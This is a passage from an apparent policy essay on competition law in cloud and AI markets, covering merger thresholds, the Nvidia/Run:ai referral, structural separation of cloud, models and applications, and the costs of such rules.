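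In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded its cloud inquiry, finding that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market for basic cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It also found that Microsoft made some of its software, such as Windows Server, more expensive to run on rival clouds. Amazon and Google need Microsoft's software to serve many of their customers, so Microsoft clearly controls an input to its rivals' services.

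The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider in early 2026 whether to investigate giving both companies "strategic market status", but it did not impose remedies itself. The law behind that status lets the regulator write separate rules for each company. Such rules can fit the problem better than the DMA's fixed list, but they take longer to write because the regulator must first investigate the company and then consult on each requirement.

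The EU's Data Act applies to all cloud providers, including Google. Since September 2025, customers have been able to leave with at most two months' notice, and from January 2027 providers can't charge them for moving. A customer that moves will still have to pay its own engineers to rewrite software that works only on its old cloud.

Older competition law can sometimes force a company to supply a rival. American courts rarely order this, and in 2004 the Supreme Court stressed that businesses are generally free to choose their customers. The EU's Court of Justice went further in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that opened its platform to outside developers may break the law by refusing access to one of them, even if that developer can survive without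 it.

This reasoning might apply to a company that sells access to its AI model and then cuts off a competing application, but only if the company is already dominant. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives more than half of business spending on model APIs, but Anthropic hasn't held that share long enough to make dominance clear.

### Acquisitions below the thresholds

Merger rules use thresholds so that authorities don't have to examine every small deal. The EU's main test requires the companies to have combined worldwide revenue above €5 billion, and at least two of them to each have EU revenue above €250 million. This test can miss purchases of AI start-ups, which can be worth billions before they have much revenue.

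| Kind of deal | Why merger rules may miss it | Example and result |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a company with little revenue | Thresholds count past sales | Nvidia and Run:ai: EU approval in 2024 |
| Licensing technology and hiring the staff | The company itself isn't sold | Microsoft and Inflection: British approval in 2024 |
| Buying a minority stake and signing a cloud contract | The investor may not gain control | Microsoft and OpenAI: the CMA found no merger in 2025 |

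Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, makes software that divides AI chips among computing jobs. In 2024, Nvidia agreed to buy it for a reported $700 million. Run:ai had negligible revenue, according to EU Reporter, so the deal fell below both the EU's and Italy's thresholds for merger review. But Italian law lets the competition authority "call in" a smaller deal for review if it might seriously threaten competition. The authority called in the Run:ai deal and then referred it to the European Commission, which approved the purchase without conditions.

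Nvidia sued the European Commission in January 2025 for accepting Italy's referral of the Run:ai deal, according to *Catch me if you can*, an analysis by the law firm Weil. The dispute follows from a 2024 ruling about Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't accept a referral from a country that has no power to review the deal itself. Italy did have that power over Run:ai, but Nvidia argues in its pleas on EUR-Lex that the power is "loosely defined" and that the Italian authority can use it after the event. *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told* (Boyce, 2026) reports that Nvidia told the judges the Commission's approach affects all its deals.

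The case is before the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, which heard the arguments in March 2026. If Nvidia wins, Italy could still call in small deals under its own law, but the Commission would find it harder to review their effect on Europe as a whole. Nvidia has a point about uncertainty, since a buyer can't tell in advance whether an authority will have concerns about a deal. An Irish regulator quoted by MLex defends call-in powers as "pro-business", because countries have introduced them while raising their ordinary thresholds. Ireland reviews many mergers that have very little impact on competition, and higher thresholds would spare those companies a review.

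Authorities could also use the price of a deal to decide whether to review it. Germany reviews some purchases above €400 million even if the target earns very little, and the United States generally requires companies to report deals above about $130 million. A price threshold would probably have covered the Run:ai deal in more places, but such thresholds only work if the parties structure the deal as a purchase. Under American practice, an exclusive licence can count as buying an asset, while a non-exclusive one usually doesn't, so the wording of Nvidia's licence from Groq matters.

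Hiring a company's staff can also count as a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and licensed its models. The CMA decided that it could review the deal because the team and its know-how together counted as a business, but it found no serious threat to competition. It also concluded that Microsoft had gained strong influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to full control. A partnership can therefore deepen for years without any single step clearly qualifying as a merger.

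All three reviews in the table ended without a ban, so closing the gaps in the thresholds would not by itself block many deals. Authorities also need a convincing account of how a deal would cause harm. The General Court accepted such an account in September 2026, when it upheld the Commission's ban on Booking's purchase of the Swedish flight agency eTraveli.

According to *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* (Schrepel, 2026), Booking had 60% to 70% of the market for online hotel agencies in Europe but was not dominant in flights. The Commission feared that if Booking bought a flight agency, people who booked a flight would then book a hotel through the same company. The court held that adding even a few tenths of a percentage point to Booking's hotel share could be enough to count against the purchase, because it would help to keep a weakly competitive market as it was. The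 ruling gives authorities a way to act against companies that expand to protect a core market, the motive that Carlton and Waldman describe. Schrepel thinks the court set narrow conditions, and Booking can still appeal.

### Keeping businesses apart

Structural separation would bar a platform from owning businesses that compete with its business customers, which would remove the conflict of interest that other rules try to control. Lina Khan, who later led the US Federal Trade Commission, argued for it in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). A platform that competes with its own business customers has a reason to treat them worse and can often see their confidential data. A regulator that only forbids discrimination has to watch thousands of small decisions about rankings, prices and delays. Under separation, the regulator has less to watch because the platform gains much less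 from favouring a business it can't own. Khan points out that the United States long used such separations for railroads, banks, television networks and telephone companies.

Her argument depends partly on how independent businesses respond when a platform enters their market. The evidence is mixed. Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019) found that when Google seemed likely to enter a category of Android apps, developers improved the affected apps less and raised their prices, but put more work into other apps. But Jens Foerderer and colleagues (2018) found that makers of other photography apps released more major updates after Google released its Photos app in 2015, possibly because Google's entry attracted new users to the whole category.

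The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 and its later amendments generally bar an American company that controls an ordinary bank from also making cars or running shops. Otherwise the company could have the bank lend it money cheaply and refuse loans to its competitors. Depositors might not notice the risk, because the government insures their money.

*Related Lending* (2003), by Rafael La Porta and colleagues, documents this danger in Mexican banks in the 1990s. About a fifth of business loans went to companies connected with the bank's owners, at interest rates about four percentage points lower than other borrowers paid. The connected borrowers also defaulted more often.

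In 2026, the law professor Todd Zywicki argued against separating banking and commerce. A common objection to the separation is that it protects banks from new competitors. Walmart applied for a limited banking licence in 2005 but withdrew in 2007 after banks campaigned against it. Critics also argue that limits on loans between a bank and its sister companies could prevent most of the abuse that separation is meant to stop.

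Evidence from Mexico also supports the case against these laws. In 2002 the retailer Elektra opened Banco Azteca branches in all its shops at once, which a ban on shops owning banks would have prevented. Elektra had sold goods on credit for decades, so it already had payment records for many customers whom other banks ignored. Miriam Bruhn and Inessa Love (2014) compared towns with and without these shops and found that the bank raised the number of people running informal businesses by 7.6% and total employment by 1.4%.

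Compute can work like credit, since a cloud company can favour its own laboratory much as the Mexican banks favoured their owners' companies.

### Separating cloud, models and applications

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply this tradition to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They treat computing power as infrastructure and suggest separating the layers of the AI supply chain. They also discuss rules against discrimination and publicly owned computing capacity, neither of which would require breaking up any company.

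| Where the law separates | Who would have to change | What it would prevent | What might be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from cloud | Google, Amazon | A cloud company keeping its best chips for itself | Chips designed for particular data centres |
| Cloud from models | Google, Amazon, Microsoft | A cloud company delaying a rival developer | Google's ability to train on its own chips |
| Models from applications | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | A model maker cutting off a rival coding tool | Fixing a tool's faults by retraining the model |

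The line between models and applications would be the hardest to draw. ChatGPT is an application, but people use it mainly to talk to the model. A strict separation would force OpenAI to hand its chatbot to another company, which might then have more power over users than OpenAI has now. Shared ownership could also weaken any separation, as it did for the coal railroads. If a law barred Google from running an AI laboratory but let it keep a large stake in Anthropic, Google would still have a reason to favour Anthropic over other laboratories.

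A ban on combining cloud and models could reduce the supply of compute. Google could comply by closing its cloud business to outsiders and keeping its chips for Gemini. Anthropic would then lose one of its main suppliers. The law would barely affect Meta, which trains models mostly on its own chips.

### What these limits cost

Separation can raise prices when both halves still have market power. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of an AI service at a price of P, and supplying it costs nothing. The table compares three arrangements in which only one company owns the cloud.

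| | Cloud and model in one company | Cloud and model as separate monopolists | Separate cloud, many competing developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price the cloud company charges developers | None | 50 | 50 |
| Price customers pay | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Units sold | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Customers' surplus | 1,250 | 312.5 | 1,250 |

In the middle case, the developer adds its own profit margin to the cloud company's, which economists call double marginalisation. This disappears when developers compete, but customers are then no better off than with one integrated company unless separation also leads to better models.

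Several American states barred oil refiners from running their own petrol stations, partly to protect independent dealers. Michael Vita, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, estimated in 2000 that these laws raised petrol prices by about 2.6 cents a gallon. But refiners generally had competitors, so the danger the laws addressed was smaller than where there is only one railroad or cloud provider.

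Competition cases can also take too long to help anyone. The Commission began investigating Google's Android contracts in 2015 and fined the company in 2018, but Google's last appeal failed only in July 2026 (Law360, *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*). French officials raided Nvidia in September 2023, and their investigation was close to its end but still unfinished in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). By then Nvidia's customers had moved on to newer chips. The DMA is faster, but Amazon and Microsoft will not have to comply until about 19 months after the cloud investigations began. OpenAI's computing power at least tripled in 2025 alone, so the market can change a lot in that time.

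Rules written to limit large technology companies can protect other large companies from competition. The EU's Data Act lets people who own connected products, such as cars and tractors, have the data those products generate sent to another business, unless that business is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. A start-up can therefore use a car's data to compete with the carmaker's own services, but Google can't get the data this way even if the car's owner wants to share it.

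The DMA may also have delayed one of Twitter's strongest challengers. Meta launched Threads, a similar social network, in July 2023 and let people join with their Instagram accounts. It waited until December to open Threads in the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. Meta used its position in one market to enter another, but this gave Twitter's users an alternative that few start-ups could have offered.

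A general ban on expansion would do more harm. If the law had confined Google to search in 2005, Google could not have bought Android, and phone makers would have had one fewer alternative when the iPhone appeared. Today the same ban would remove Gemini, the closest competitor to ChatGPT by number of users, and the Google chips that some developers use instead of Nvidia's.
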